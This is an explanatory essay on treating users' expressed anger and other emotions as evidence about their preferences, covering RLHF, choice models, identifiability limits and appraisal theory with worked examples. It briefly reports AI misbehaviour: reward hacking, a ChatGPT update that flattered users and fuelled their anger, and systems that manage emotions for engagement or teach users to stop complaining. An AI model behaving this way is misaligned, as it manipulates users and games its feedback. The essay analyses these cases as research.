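# Expressed emotion as evidence about human preferences

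## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who use AI systems show anger, distress and sometimes enthusiasm in response to them. An expressed emotion is an emotion as it appears in words, voice, face, gesture or an emoji, whether or not the person feels it. Developers try to build systems that learn what people want from what they say and do, including their emotional reactions. How much those reactions reveal about a person's preferences is unsettled.

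Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to correct one date in a long project plan. The assistant corrects the date, but it also renumbers the headings, turns her paragraphs into bullet points and changes the font. She replies, "I wanted ONE date fixed. Why do you always wreck everything?" Taken literally, her message is partly false, because the assistant has not always done this and the plan is still readable. It also contains no instruction. The assistant's next step should depend on how it should interpret her anger.

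Her reaction could be evidence about her values. She probably would not be this upset over a font unless the edits had touched something she cares about, such as control over her own work. In that case, the assistant should restore the layout, keep the corrected date, and afterward change only what she asks it to. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether she objects to all unrequested edits or only to edits in documents that a client has already seen.

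Or she may be having a bad day. The plan is due in ten minutes, she slept badly, and last week she thanked the assistant for tidying a similar file. In that case, her anger is temporary and distorts what she says. The assistant should still undo the changes, because she wants them gone now, but it should not store a new rule about her. A careful assistant might ask her again when she is calm and rely on what she says then.

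The assistant could also treat the anger as something to manage, with the aim of calming the user. It apologises and says how maddening that must have been, and the exchange counts as a success if her next message is friendlier, whether or not the old layout comes back. Managing feelings can also mean stirring them up, which a company that profits from long conversations has some reason to do.

An apology and a restored layout would suit all these readings, so the difference between them may not show until a week later, when she opens another file and the assistant either changes her headings or leaves them alone.

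"Evidence" here has its ordinary statistical meaning. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds that she objects to unasked edits, and an outburst like hers is three times as likely from someone who objects as from someone who doesn't. That likelihood ratio of three moves the odds to three to one, or 75 percent. If a tired person would have exploded either way, the ratio is one and the assistant should stay at 50 percent. A bad mood can also lower the ratio without reducing it to one. These numbers are invented, but much of the disagreement between people who take anger seriously and people who discount it as mood is about the size of that ratio.

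Companies already record such reactions, though not always to learn about the person. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of Claude Code, its coding assistant. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code scans prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that the flag does not change the model's responses and only lets the company track whether frustration rises or falls between releases. This is an outsider's reading of the code, and Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If Kim is right, the anger is used as evidence about the product, not about any one user's values. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that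 a signal collected for one purpose can later be used for others.

### How assistants learn what people prefer

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect people's judgements of its answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer as a single number. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

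In most of these judgements, a person compares two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation. One answer is blunt advice to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other is warmer, with reassurance that the panic is normal and a suggestion to do a single practice run. If people pick the warmer answer often enough, the reward model will score warmth higher in general. To turn these choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options exponentially more often.

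A comparison shows only which of two answers a person preferred, and both may be wrong. Developers can also ask for ratings, such as one to five, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. All of these methods produce a score that stands in for what people want, and Lambert warns that training too hard on such a score makes the model worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without delivering what the score was meant to measure.

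RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics or code, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones, but no automatic check can show whether a particular user minds having her headings renumbered. The people who supply the comparisons for RLHF are mostly paid professionals, and they have never seen her project plan.

Her own reaction could help to fill that gap. Implicit feedback is information about satisfaction that a developer gets from what users already do or say, without asking for a rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for it in two large collections of real conversations with chatbots. They labelled 109 conversations by hand, turn by turn, and found that in the later turns of long conversations more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer, little of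 it praise. Their labels, taken from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, divide complaints into four types: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something missing. The angry user's message would fit somewhere between the second and third types, but the labels don't record how angry she was.

*DRIFT* (2025), which presents a method for training on users' dissatisfaction, also reports an imbalance towards complaint in another set of real chats, with dissatisfaction at 12 percent and satisfaction at 5 percent. Silence is harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may be satisfied with an answer and still not copy it, and that some answers are more likely than others to provoke a reaction, regardless of quality. A system that learned only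 from outbursts would learn mostly about the kinds of mistake that provoke them.

People reveal much of this information unintentionally. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write that people "leak" information about what they want, and give the example of someone who switches a robot off in a panic to prevent a disaster. They treat this as a choice between pressing the button, which stops the robot, and doing nothing, which lets it carry on. Since the person pressed the button, they must prefer that the robot stop. The robot should conclude that whatever it was about to do was very bad, and avoid it in future.

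The panic plays no part in this calculation, since the robot would learn the same thing from someone who pressed the button calmly. Treating the user's anger as evidence means claiming that the anger adds evidence beyond the complaint itself, which is more than Jeon and colleagues need to claim for their example.

### Preferences, values and two senses of emotion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats a preference as a comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers X to Y. A person's preferences together rank outcomes. The user ranks a plan with one corrected date above a plan with one corrected date and a new layout. Economists traditionally infer such rankings from choices and call them revealed preferences. One could also infer them from a person's feelings or from her considered judgement, and the results may differ. For example, the user might choose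 to delete the assistant during her outburst and regret it by evening.

A value is something a person continues to care about and would stand by on reflection. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. If so, knowing what the user prefers for this one file does not tell us why she prefers it. She may take pride in the layout, a client may have approved it, or another program may read the headings and fail if they change. Any of these reasons would explain her anger, but they have different implications for what she would want in the next file.

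Felt emotion is the emotional state a person is in, whether or not it shows. It can differ from expressed emotion, since the user might type in capitals while calm because capitals get results, or write "no worries" while furious. Philosophers disagree about what a felt emotion is, and have described emotions as experiences, evaluations and motivations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion finds no theory that escapes counterexamples.

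### Affective computing

Long before chatbots, engineers were working on machines that respond to emotion, in a field called affective computing. Its founder was Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the MIT Media Lab. In *Affective Computing*, a memoir for the first issue of a journal devoted to the field, Picard (2010) recalls building systems in the early 1990s to search collections of images and video. Her methods could detect edges and textures but couldn't find what mattered to the person looking. Reading neuroscience persuaded her, reluctantly, that emotion was part of the answer. She feared for her reputation, and one reviewer of her first paper on the subject did think it better suited to an in-flight magazine. She still renamed her research group "Affective Computing" in August 1995.

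Picard writes in her memoir that "emotions signal what matters, what you care about", which is the idea behind the evidence reading. She had already applied it to software that learns its user's preferences in her 1995 technical report, also titled *Affective Computing*. She suggested that such software should notice when the user was getting frustrated with it and adjust, for example, how many news stories it delivered. Her slides for a later talk, *Emotional Intelligence in Agents and Interactive Computers* (Picard, 2005), describe an office character who does the opposite. He barges in with useless advice, ignores the listener's growing annoyance and, when told to go away, winks and does a little dance.

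But the field also tried to calm people down. *Affective Computing for HCI* (Picard, 1999) describes both aims. Picard's group was fitting computer mice with pressure sensors so that users could vent at a program and designers could learn what had irritated them. The group was also building software to reduce frustration that the software could neither explain nor fix.

Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, tested software meant to calm users on 70 people. Each played a computer game for five minutes, and for half of them the character kept freezing while the clock ran. Depending on the group, the computer then did not address their feelings, let them report problems and vent, or responded with sympathy and an apology. Everyone then played a deliberately dull version without delays for at least three minutes, and could continue for up to twenty. People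 who had received sympathy played significantly longer than those in either other group.

The researchers took the longer play as a sign of relief from frustration. That may be right, but people whose first game had run smoothly also played longer when the program was sympathetic, and they had much less frustration to relieve. Some of the effect may therefore be that people like a program that seems considerate. Either way, the study measured success by time spent with the product. The sympathetic program did not fix the delays or need to learn anything about what its users valued.

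### The argument for reading emotion as evidence

The case for counting expressed emotion as evidence about values rests on five premises. They connect what a person cares about to what she feels, what she feels to what she shows, and what she shows to what a system should do. Each premise can have exceptions. If the user's feelings often have nothing to do with what she cares about, or her words often misstate her feelings, the three-to-one ratio in the example shrinks towards one, but her anger is still evidence about her values as long as the ratio stays above one.

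1. Emotions depend on how events bear on what a person cares about. The user is angry because the edits touched something that matters to her, which is roughly what appraisal theories of emotion hold; Bonard, in *The Belief–Desire Appraisal Theory of Emotion*, traces emotions to rapid evaluations that operate on pairs of beliefs and desires. Yet Picard's 1995 report cites a large body of evidence that feelings can also arise without any such evaluation.

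2. What people express depends on what they feel. The capitals and the exaggeration are there because she is angry, and a calmer user would have written a calmer message. The trouble is that people mask and perform emotions to suit the company they are in, following what the psychologist Paul Ekman called display rules.

3. An observer who knows the context can therefore infer what the person cares about. The assistant knows what it changed and what she had asked for, so it can work back from her reaction to the likely reason. But the same outburst fits many combinations of beliefs, values and plain mistakes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that a person is trying to defeat her own preferences.

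4. What the observer infers deserves weight. If she cares about control over her documents, that is a reason for the assistant to leave them alone. Some of what people reveal in strong emotion deserves little weight, however, as when Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots for going along with requests that they should have refused.

5. Acting on the inference leaves the signal informative. Once the assistant has adjusted to her anger, her next outburst or her next thank-you must still mean what it would have meant before. Training can break that link, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, that flattered people and fuelled their anger while the users who tried it before launch seemed to like it.

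## What it means to treat emotion as noise

Discounting what people say in anger seems sensible, but a system that learns preferences has to do it with a formula, and the usual formula has no term for anger. Designers can give an angry user's words less weight, but this correction is cruder than it seems.

### The choice model

The Boltzmann model needs a reward for each option, a number for how much the person wants the result. Jeon and colleagues apply the model to almost anything a person does around a robot, in a formalism they call reward-rational choice. The learner first needs the set of options that the person chose from, which may be implicit. It also needs a grounding function, written ψ, that maps each option to an outcome, because a sentence or a button press has no reward of its own. If r is the person's reward function, the probability that she picks option c is

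P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. The learner cannot see r, so it gives each candidate for r a starting probability. After watching her choose, it multiplies each of these by the probability of her choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is an ordinary Bayesian update.

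Suppose a person panics and presses a robot's off button. The grounding function maps doing nothing to the path the robot had planned. It maps pressing the button to the same path up to that moment, after which the robot stands still. The press then counts as choosing the second path over the first.

Jeon and colleagues want the robot to conclude that its plan had a "tragically low reward", but the formula does not justify that conclusion. With β = 2, a person presses the button with probability 0.88 if stopping is better by one unit, and with probability almost exactly 1 if it is better by a hundred. If the robot initially considers these two cases, a nuisance and a disaster, equally likely, the press should raise its probability of a disaster to only 53 percent. A bystander who could see the person panic would be much surer.

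The same arithmetic applies to words. Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want a draft deleted (a reward difference of +1 in favour of deletion) or kept (−1). She types "delete it". With β = 2, she would type this with probability 0.88 if she wanted the draft deleted and 0.12 if she wanted it kept, so the assistant's probability that she wants it deleted rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

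Now suppose she typed it in capitals, with swearing, and the designers set β to 0.2 for angry messages because they think angry people are unreliable. The two probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45, and the belief rises only to 0.55. The likelihood ratio in this example is e^β, so it drops from about 7.4 to about 1.2. The learner uses the anger only to select β, and does not take into account whether a person who wants the draft deleted is more likely to be angry than a person who wants it kept.

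### Four ways to handle an angry message

People who call emotion noise may mean different things by it, and those meanings can lead a learner to different answers. A learner that also counts the anger as evidence will reach another answer still. The table continues the draft example with invented numbers.

| Treatment | What the learner assumes about an angry user | Belief in deletion after "delete it" | Belief in deletion after "keep it" |
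|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | She slips as often as a calm user (β = 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Lower β | She slips more often, in both directions (β = 0.2) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Systematic bias | Anger pushes her towards saying "delete it" | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Separate observation | She is twice as likely to be this angry if she wants the draft gone (β = 2 for her words) | 0.94 | 0.21 |

For the systematic bias, I assumed that an angry user says "delete it" 90 percent of the time when she wants it deleted and 60 percent of the time when she doesn't.

 

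Her angry "delete it" is then weak evidence of what she wants, while an angry "keep it" is strong evidence, because her anger was pushing her to say the opposite. Lowering β treats the two messages alike and loses most of that information.

Another difference appears when messages are repeated. Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, assuming the signals are independent given the reward. Ten furious messages at β = 0.2 then carry as much weight as one calm message at β = 2, and the learner's belief in deletion returns to 0.88. This is correct if each message is a separate, independent error. If a single bad mood produced all ten, the last nine add very little evidence, but the learner still becomes confident, even though it lowered β out of caution.

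Treating the anger as a separate observation means giving her words full weight and adding a second factor for how likely she would be to get this angry in each case. This factor can also count against her words. Someone who has spent a week on the draft may be furious because she wants to keep it. If anger is half as likely from a user who wants the draft gone, the belief that she wants it gone after "delete it" is 0.79 instead of 0.94. A learner needs some theory of what makes people angry to set this factor, and appraisal-based models are an attempt to provide one.

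### Why an outburst is a poor fit for a choice model

A paid rater comparing two answers can see both options on the screen. When a user types "Why do you always wreck everything?", the learner has to assume what else the user could have typed. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can get these implicit options wrong and draw worse conclusions as a result.

What the learner infers can depend heavily on what it assumes her alternative was. If it assumes that she could only have said nothing and lived with the edits, her outburst shows that she wants them undone. But if it assumes that her alternative was a polite complaint, the learner can infer nothing from the outburst. Both messages lead to the edits being undone, so the formula gives each a probability of one half whatever she wants.

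The grounding function is also a problem, because "wreck everything" doesn't describe an outcome. The nearest case in the formalism is probably punishment. Jeon and colleagues map a punishment to the behaviour the person had expected, because in experiments they cite, people rewarded or punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations. Anger at an assistant fits this fairly well, since it suggests that the user expected something better. But a punishment is always −1, so a sigh would count the same as a scream.

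Jeon and colleagues also suggest learning from the kind of feedback a person gives. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it presumably had a reason. The same idea could apply to someone who shouts when she could have asked, as long as she chose to shout. People often shout without choosing to, and Jeon and colleagues accept that their formalism won't fit every type of feedback.

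The model also assumes, oddly, that people make mistakes only when picking an option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option. An angry user may well have made an earlier mistake, such as believing that the assistant deleted a paragraph when it only moved it.

### Modelling the bias

If errors have a pattern, a learner can try to model it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes she could quit. A learner that allows only for random error will conclude that she wants to smoke.

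Evans and colleagues use the test case of a person walking around a small grid of streets with a donut shop and a vegetarian café. A reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, so a nearby donut can tempt someone who set out for the café. The walker ends up at the donut shop on two trips out of three. On the other trip, she takes a longer route to the café that avoids passing the shop. A learner whose model leaves out this kind of temptation infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner, which infers preferences, beliefs and biases together, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

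Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent agreed, with a margin of error of seven points. This nearly even split shows at most that the model reasons somewhat as people do. Still, the simpler type of learner would miss evidence like the detour. Similarly, if a user calmly turns on a confirmation step for deletions and later shouts "delete it" twice, the earlier choice is also evidence of what the user wants.

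A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, because nobody can check a learner's answer against a real person's reward function. In one simulation of merging into traffic, a driver who planned well ahead merged in much the same way however much she cared about speed, so the learner found out almost nothing about her preferences. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged if she didn't. Watching her removed about half of the learner's uncertainty.

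This worked because the learner had an accurate model of the driver's bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume Boltzmann noise instead, it could do worse than if it had not updated on the behaviour at all. Specifying the type of bias without its exact strength was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. If anger makes people drop their politeness, an assistant with a good model of anger might learn more from an angry user than from a polite one. But none of the simulated people had emotions, so this is conjecture.

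Another option is to keep the Boltzmann model and lower β only where a bias seems likely. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge estimate the probability that a cognitive bias had produced each choice in the training data, and used a lower β where the estimate was higher. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, on questions designed to mislead people. On the larger of two question sets, the model trained this way answered correctly 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training.

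With a fixed β, accuracy fell to about 1.7 percent, and a value of 0.1 did no better than 1, presumably because lowering the weight of every comparison equally leaves the biased ones in the majority. Horter and colleagues also had the judge look at the answer a person chose, as well as whether the question was a trap, so that people who avoided the trap kept their full weight. A rule that lowers β for everything an angry user says would discount even her accurate statements, such as that she asked for one change and got several.

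But their questions had right answers, and there is nothing comparable to check against when deciding whether a user wants her draft deleted. Horter and colleagues see a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences. They defend the practice by limiting it to cases where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. It is much less clear that a preference expressed in anger is one of those cases.

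### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All of these methods start from an assumption about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without one. They model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her rationality and irrationality. The learner observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R), though they make the generous assumption that it knows what she would do in every possible situation.

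Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward.

The user whose plan the assistant reformatted may want her layout left alone and be complaining to get that. She may love the new layout but always do the opposite of what would get her what she wants. Or she may want nothing and simply complain whenever headings change. All three explanations predict the same messages, so a longer record of her messages won't show which is right. Recording her face and voice won't either, because a scowl is also behaviour, and a planner can produce scowls as well as messages.

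The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. The person who wants nothing is very simple by this measure, since the program needs little beyond a description of her behaviour. The perverse person is about as simple as the sensible one, because the only difference is a minus sign added to both the rewards and the planner. They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include a lot of detail about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

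Economists face a related problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results going back to the 1990s showing that, without further restrictions, choices do not determine a unique combination of rewards, beliefs and discounting. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a narrower version for a user who misperceives successes and failures at a constant rate. She acts exactly like an accurate user in a different environment, so an observer who sees only her actions can do no better than guess which she is. Likewise, a user might complain often because the assistant often fails, or because she sees failures that aren't there. An assistant that keeps a record of its own edits has more evidence than the observer in this proof, who sees no results.

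Armstrong later illustrated the problem with an alien who is trying to understand humans. Members of her species are sincere when they speak in public and under strong emotion. She notices that what humans say depends on whether they are in public or private, and whether they are upset or calm, and concludes that they are sincere in public, emotional speech and insincere in calm, private speech. She finds plenty of support for this. For example, humans mock powerful people in private but praise them in public, and their servile behavior matches the praise.

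She is hard to correct. If people calmly explain to her in private that she has it backwards, she politely agrees but gives the explanation no weight. If they make an emotional public appeal instead, she notices that something is off and adds a rule that emotional speech staged for her benefit doesn't count. The new rule is true, but it makes her overall theory harder to correct.

A learner that lowers β for anger makes the opposite assumption and can get stuck in it the same way. If a user shouts that she means what she says when she is angry, the learner discounts the statement because she shouted it. One of Armstrong's readers suggested testing whether heated speech is more or less sincere by finding a fact that people have a motive to lie about, and checking whether heated or calm statements match it more often. That could work for facts, but with preferences the tester would first have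 to decide which behaviour shows what the person really wants, which is the point in dispute.

### Can labels or better assumptions break the tie?

People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must have some way to choose between explanations that fit the same behavior equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone. An obvious reply to the theorem is that developers could give machines the same assumptions, either directly or by labelling enough outbursts as sincere or insincere.

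In a blog post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong objects that labels amount to "just asking humans again, at a meta level". If a user's words can mislead, so can her later report on whether she meant them, and if somebody else does the labelling, the learner picks up that person's biases. This is right, but imperfect labels can still be useful. On their larger question set, Horter and colleagues used only 20 labelled examples per type of bias to correct their judge where it was consistently wrong. Compared with a fixed β, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge then recognised with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by one point or less for the four types where the judge was close to guessing. Labels for angry messages would probably help to the extent that people can tell which outbursts are sincere.

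Better assumptions also work when they hold. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to learn, from people's yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, how they trade off one kind of mistake against the other. In that setting, a learner can recover someone's exact preferences even if their decisions are not optimal. But this requires researchers to fix the form of the problem in advance, which is harder with an outburst because it may be about the font, the deadline or a bad night's sleep.

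A learner can also intervene to test for bias. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose confirmation bias by forcing a run of failures on the user, since a biased user sticks with the failing option while an unbiased one gives up on it. The test can fail if the user misperceives results at a constant rate. An assistant that deliberately botched a file to study the user's reaction might learn something, but she would be right to be angry. It would be kinder to ask her later what she meant, although treating her calm answer as decisive is another normative assumption.

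Armstrong suggests using emotion as one of the assumptions. He imagines three versions of an experiment in which something irrelevant to a product changes what people will pay for it. If the cause is a random number, everyone calls the effect a bias. If the seller has insulted or complimented the buyer, it looks less like a bias, and if the whole exchange is going to be broadcast, he thinks paying a different price is perfectly rational. These are his intuitions, not experimental results, but they suggest that people already use emotion to decide which behaviour reflects a value and which is a mistake. He proposes training a system to recognise the main human emotions, and the stories people tell about themselves, before it tries to interpret what they say about their values.

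In an earlier post, also headed *Normative assumptions*, he gives an example about regret in which someone randomly receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says she is happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. If the learner assumes that expressed regret is true, it can conclude that she prefers the sword. One absurd explanation is still possible, in which she wants the sword, tries to lie about it and fails. Repeated trials help, because if she also tries to get the sword whenever she can, the simplest remaining explanation is that she is rational.

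The assumption is only sometimes true. A person may hide her disappointment if the iPhone came from a beloved but formal relative. Once the learner needs a complicated account of when regret is honest, favouring simple explanations no longer rules out many of them. Armstrong also warns that regret needs to be balanced against other assumptions, or the result could be a system that merely minimises regret. Such a system might score well by teaching people to stop complaining.

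## Working back from an emotional reaction to what a person cares about

Appraisal theory is the usual theory of what makes people angry. Its supporters hold that a person evaluates an event against her goals, expectations and standards, and that her emotion arises from this evaluation rather than from the event alone. Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, give the example of a dessert, which delights a child and distresses someone with diabetes.

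If this is right, an observer who knows what happened and sees a person's reaction can infer that person's goals. A guest who looks dismayed at the cake probably has some reason to avoid it.

### What anger, distress and enthusiasm imply

Appraisal theorists disagree about how many things people evaluate. Most lists include whether the event helps or hinders the person's goals, who caused it, how likely it seemed beforehand and whether the person can do anything about it. These evaluations explain much of what people feel. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 6,000 real-life events in which a classifier received ratings of each event on 25 appraisal dimensions. It picked the emotion the person had reported from a list of 14 with 51 percent accuracy, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing.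 Its errors suggest that either the ratings leave something out or people use different words for similar feelings.

Anger, distress and enthusiasm typically come with different appraisals. The last column applies these appraisals to the user who asked an assistant to correct one date in her project plan.

| Reaction | Her goals | Blame or credit | Expectation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | The event got in their way | Someone else is to blame | It should have gone differently | The assistant changed the whole layout |
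| Distress | The event got in their way or threatens to | Nobody in particular | She may see no way to put it right | The file won't open and the meeting is in ten minutes |
| Enthusiasm | The event helped | Perhaps someone else deserves credit | It went better than she expected | The assistant noticed that two deadlines clash |

These are only tendencies. People also get angry at doors they walk into.

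Expectations affect how strongly a person reacts, or at least how strongly others think she will. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, review their own experiments in which people judged how a gambler felt after a bet. The judgements depended on both the amount won and how it compared with what the gambler could have expected to win. People thought that winning less than expected would hurt more than winning more than expected by the same amount would please, and that narrowly missing a bigger prize would feel worse than missing it by a wide margin. A furious message to an assistant might therefore come from a user who cares a great deal about her layout, or from one who cares moderately but had trusted the assistant completely.

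What the anger is about also matters. Ong and colleagues distinguish being angry from being angry at a bad outcome or at the unfair process behind it, because these states lead to different behaviour. They consider this distinction one of the hardest problems for computer models of emotion, since most of them just label a person as angry or not. If a user is angry about the new font in the project plan, a better font would satisfy her if she dislikes the font itself, but not if she is angry that nobody asked her.

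### Feelings that outlast the judgement behind them

Many philosophers also think of emotions as evaluations. Martha Nussbaum argues that emotions are judgements of value, so fearing a dog involves judging that it threatens something important to you. This view has trouble explaining recalcitrant emotions, which persist against the person's own judgement. For example, a passenger may know that flying is safe and still be afraid for the whole flight. If her fear is a judgement, she judges the plane to be both dangerous and safe. People do hold contradictory beliefs, but she doesn't seem confused about the facts.

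Other philosophers compare emotions to perceptions. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them. Fear might likewise make the plane seem dangerous to the passenger even if she doesn't believe it is. The comparison slightly understates what can be wrong with her fear, though. She may well think it is irrational and try to get over it, whereas nobody thinks it irrational to see an optical illusion.

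This dispute matters less to someone trying to learn what the passenger cares about. Her fear is evidence that she wants to live, even though it doesn't match the actual danger. Similarly, suppose the user remembers, halfway through her angry message, that she had switched on automatic formatting herself. She may stay angry for several minutes even though she no longer blames the assistant. An observer who concludes from her anger that she still blames it would be wrong, but could still be right that the layout matters to her.

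Inferring what a person values from an emotion is harder when she rejects the value behind it. Someone whose family thought rest was lazy might feel guilty about taking Sundays off, even though she has believed for years that rest is good for her. Appraisal theory can explain her guilt as a response to a standard she absorbed as a child. But if her values are those she would endorse on reflection, her guilt is misleading evidence of them, and an assistant that relied on it would schedule work on her Sundays.

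### Reverse appraisal

De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, describe appraisal as a function that takes an event and a mental state and returns an emotion. Reverse appraisal takes the event and the emotion and returns the mental state. Since several mental states can produce the same emotion, the answer has to be a set of probabilities. Ong and colleagues write it as

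P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) Σₑ P(x | e) P(e | b, d, o)

The observer knows the outcome, o, which is that the assistant corrected the date and changed the layout. The expression, x, is the user's angry message. Her beliefs are b and her desires are d. The left-hand side is the probability of each combination of beliefs and desires, given the outcome and her expression.

On the right, P(b, d) is the probability of each combination of beliefs and desires before she reacted. P(e | b, d, o) is the appraisal step, the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would feel emotion e at that outcome. P(x | e) is the probability that someone who feels e would express it in this way. Σₑ adds up the results for every emotion she might be feeling, because the observer never sees the felt emotion. ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer still has to rescale the final probabilities so that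 they sum to 1.

Suppose a user who cares about being asked has an 80 percent chance of feeling angry when the assistant changes her layout. An angry user sends a message like hers 85 percent of the time, and a calm user sends one 10 percent of the time. The probability of the message is then the sum 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.70.

This fills a gap in the choice models, which had no term for anger. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants still applies. The formula rules out the perverse user, who loves the new layout and complains anyway, only because whoever supplies P(e | b, d, o) assumes that people get angry when events go against their desires. Appraisal theory is therefore another normative assumption. It is a fairly safe one, and psychologists can test it, at least against what people say about their own goals.

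The formula also makes the expression depend only on the felt emotion, which leaves out users who type angrily because it works.

### The coffee cup and the project plan

A single reaction usually has several possible explanations, and a later reaction can rule some of them out. Luo and colleagues imagine a robot that sees its user get upset after dropping a cup of coffee. She might care about the cup or about the coffee. Later she drops an empty cup and stays calm. The robot concludes that she doesn't care about the cup, so she must have been upset about the coffee.

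Luo and colleagues work this out in formal logic. In their definition, a person feels joy about an action if she believes that it brought about something she values. They call an emotion incomplete when an observer can see the emotion and the action but not which consequence the person has in mind. An incomplete emotion gives the observer a list of candidate values joined by "or". Each candidate becomes an argument that the person holds that value. If the action later has the same consequence and she shows no such emotion, this becomes an argument that she doesn't hold the value. The observer, here a robot, keeps the conclusions that no argument has defeated so far, and may have to revise them after its next observation.

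The paper proposes a method but doesn't test it on people. The method's main weakness is that it treats values as all or nothing. One calm reaction rules out the cup as something the user cares about, even if the second cup was cheap or didn't break. The method also assumes that each emotion concerns only one value, so it would go wrong if a user loved both the cup and the coffee. Probabilities handle such cases better, because a calm reaction can make an explanation less likely without ruling it out.

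Much the same reasoning applies to the project plan. Suppose the assistant considers three explanations for the user's angry message: she cares about formatting, she cares about being asked, or she cares about neither and was already in a bad mood. A week later, the assistant asks permission to restyle another document. She agrees and shows no anger at the result.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of anger at the unasked edit | Probability after the outburst | Chance of no anger after the permitted edit | Probability after both |
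|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about formatting | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| She cares about being asked | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| She is indifferent and in a bad mood | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

For the first update, the assistant multiplies each starting probability by the chance of anger, which gives 0.15, 0.21 and 0.08. It then divides each result by their sum, 0.44, to get 0.34, 0.48 and 0.18. The second update repeats these steps with the new probabilities and the chance of no anger.

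The outburst mainly lowers the probability of the bad-mood explanation, from 0.40 to 0.18. Her later calm hardly changes that probability, but it helps distinguish between caring about formatting and only wanting to be asked. If she had been angry again, the distinction would have been much sharper, because someone who only wants to be asked has little reason to object to an edit she approved. The probability that she cares about formatting would then have risen to 0.74.

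All of these numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that exactly one of the explanations is true. She might care about both formatting and being asked, or she might have been angry because she wrongly thought a paragraph was missing. The calculation also assumes that the assistant read her messages correctly, and that once you know which explanation is true, her first reaction doesn't help you predict her second.

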